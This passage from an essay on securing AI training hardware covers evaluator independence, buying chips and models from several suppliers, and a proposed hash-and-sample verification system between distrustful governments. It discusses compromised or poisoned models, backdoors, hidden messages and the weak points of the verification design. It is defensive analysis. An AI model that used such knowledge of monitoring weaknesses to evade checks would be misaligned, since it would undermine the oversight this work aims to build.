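Supermicro hired a firm to test its boards because it wanted to show that they contained no spy chips. The firm may well have been right, but a sceptic could fairly ask who chose the boards and who paid for the tests. An evaluator of a training cluster should be independent of the companies that supply it, and ideally of the developer and the government too.

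Independent scrutiny is hard to arrange in such a small field. *AI Security Priorities* has several authors who work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI laboratories and governments. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations, and say that RAND had reviewers without a financial interest check for bias. The disclosure is helpful, but it shows how few experts have no ties to either the laboratories or the state. Thiergart and colleagues let a company's own chief security officer certify its sites, which keeps government inspectors out but means the company is judging itself.

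Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest may depend on the supplier for information. NVIDIA's licence forbids reverse engineering, so an outside evaluator would need NVIDIA's permission, and probably its documents, to examine the closed parts of the driver. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that auditors might one day check AI chips for tampering, but they would need to compare the chips with a trustworthy design, which would also come from the company that made them.

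### Buying from more than one supplier

Anthropic trains its models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. This makes it less dependent on any one of those companies, but doesn't automatically make tampering harder. Suppose each of three makers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

while the chance that all three are is

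0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

If the developer uses each kind of chip for different work, it faces the 14% risk, because any one compromised maker can affect some of that work. The risk approaches the lower figure only if the developer repeats the same work on all three kinds and investigates when the results differ. The Rule of Two gets the same benefit by putting one encryptor behind another, so that an eavesdropper has to break both.

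Diversity also makes systems more complex. Thiergart argues that SL5 requires developers to make their systems radically simpler, because every additional component gives attackers another way in. A developer using three kinds of chip has to secure and update three sets of drivers, compilers and firmware.

The three chip companies aren't fully independent. TSMC manufactures chips for all three, so someone inside TSMC might be able to tamper with all of them, although making matching changes to three different designs would be very difficult. All three companies are American, so one government could pressure all of them. A Chinese developer that compared results from Huawei and NVIDIA chips would have suppliers in rival countries, which are much less likely to collude.

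A customer can similarly buy models from more than one developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When it later had a dispute with Anthropic, it could turn to the others. To detect a subverted model, however, it would have to give several models the same questions and compare the answers. This could reveal a political bias. But two uncompromised models will write different code for the same task, so for software it would make more sense to have one company's model review code written by another's, though the reviewer might still miss a subtle flaw.

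The comparison fails if all the models were compromised in the same way. Several developers might train on the same poisoned web pages, use the same compromised driver or train on one another's outputs. All four of the Pentagon's suppliers are also under American law. This matters little to the Pentagon, but the comparison would not protect a foreign ministry that bought the same four models if the US government compelled all the companies to help.

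### Checking between governments that distrust each other

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check what the other's data centres were doing. Neither would trust the other's chips, or want the other's equipment to see its secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system in which no chip has to be trusted by both sides. Here the host is the country that owns the data centre, and the inspector is the other country:

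1. A glass splitter copies the light signals that pass between the AI servers and the outside. A simple device computes hashes of the copied traffic and sends only those to the inspector. The host sees the same hashes and recomputes them, to make sure that the device isn't sending anything else.
2. The host keeps the original traffic, or enough information to recreate it.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
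4. At least three computing systems there check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and screen it for breaches of the agreement, such as the use of a model that isn't on an approved list. The host trusts one of them, the inspector another and a third party the last. They come from different supply chains, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

Each party can still use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. A small trusted processor gives the chip the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, then compares the chip's answer with the host's. A malicious chip therefore can't copy the claimed answer. This helps less if the original chip and the checking chip run the same compromised driver.

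Checking a random sample may be enough to deter a country from cheating, because it would have to avoid detection every time. But a mismatch could also come from a hardware fault, so the two governments would need to agree in advance how to tell a fault from a violation.

The design still relies on several assumptions about hardware. Both sides must be able to inspect the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which contain no digital logic. Guards and cameras must ensure that nobody rewires the equipment. The three computing systems must not share a flaw that an attacker could use against all of them. The design also puts a filter on the servers' connection to remove hidden messages from the traffic. This may create a new risk because a compromised filter, unlike a splitter, might be able to alter data on its way to the servers.

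Each side also needs some hardware that it trusts. Cankaya treats any chip that a party didn't manufacture and assemble at home as untrusted, even after inspection. The trusted processors are therefore as simple as possible, since a country may be able to make a simple chip without the most advanced factories. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

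Even if all these assumptions hold, the system could miss a hidden behaviour. Repeating the calculations wouldn't expose poison in the recorded training data, and the screening software might not recognise it. Cankaya leaves backdoor detection as an open problem. A private developer that wanted to copy the design would also have to get its trusted processor from a supplier or its own government, because it has no chip factory.
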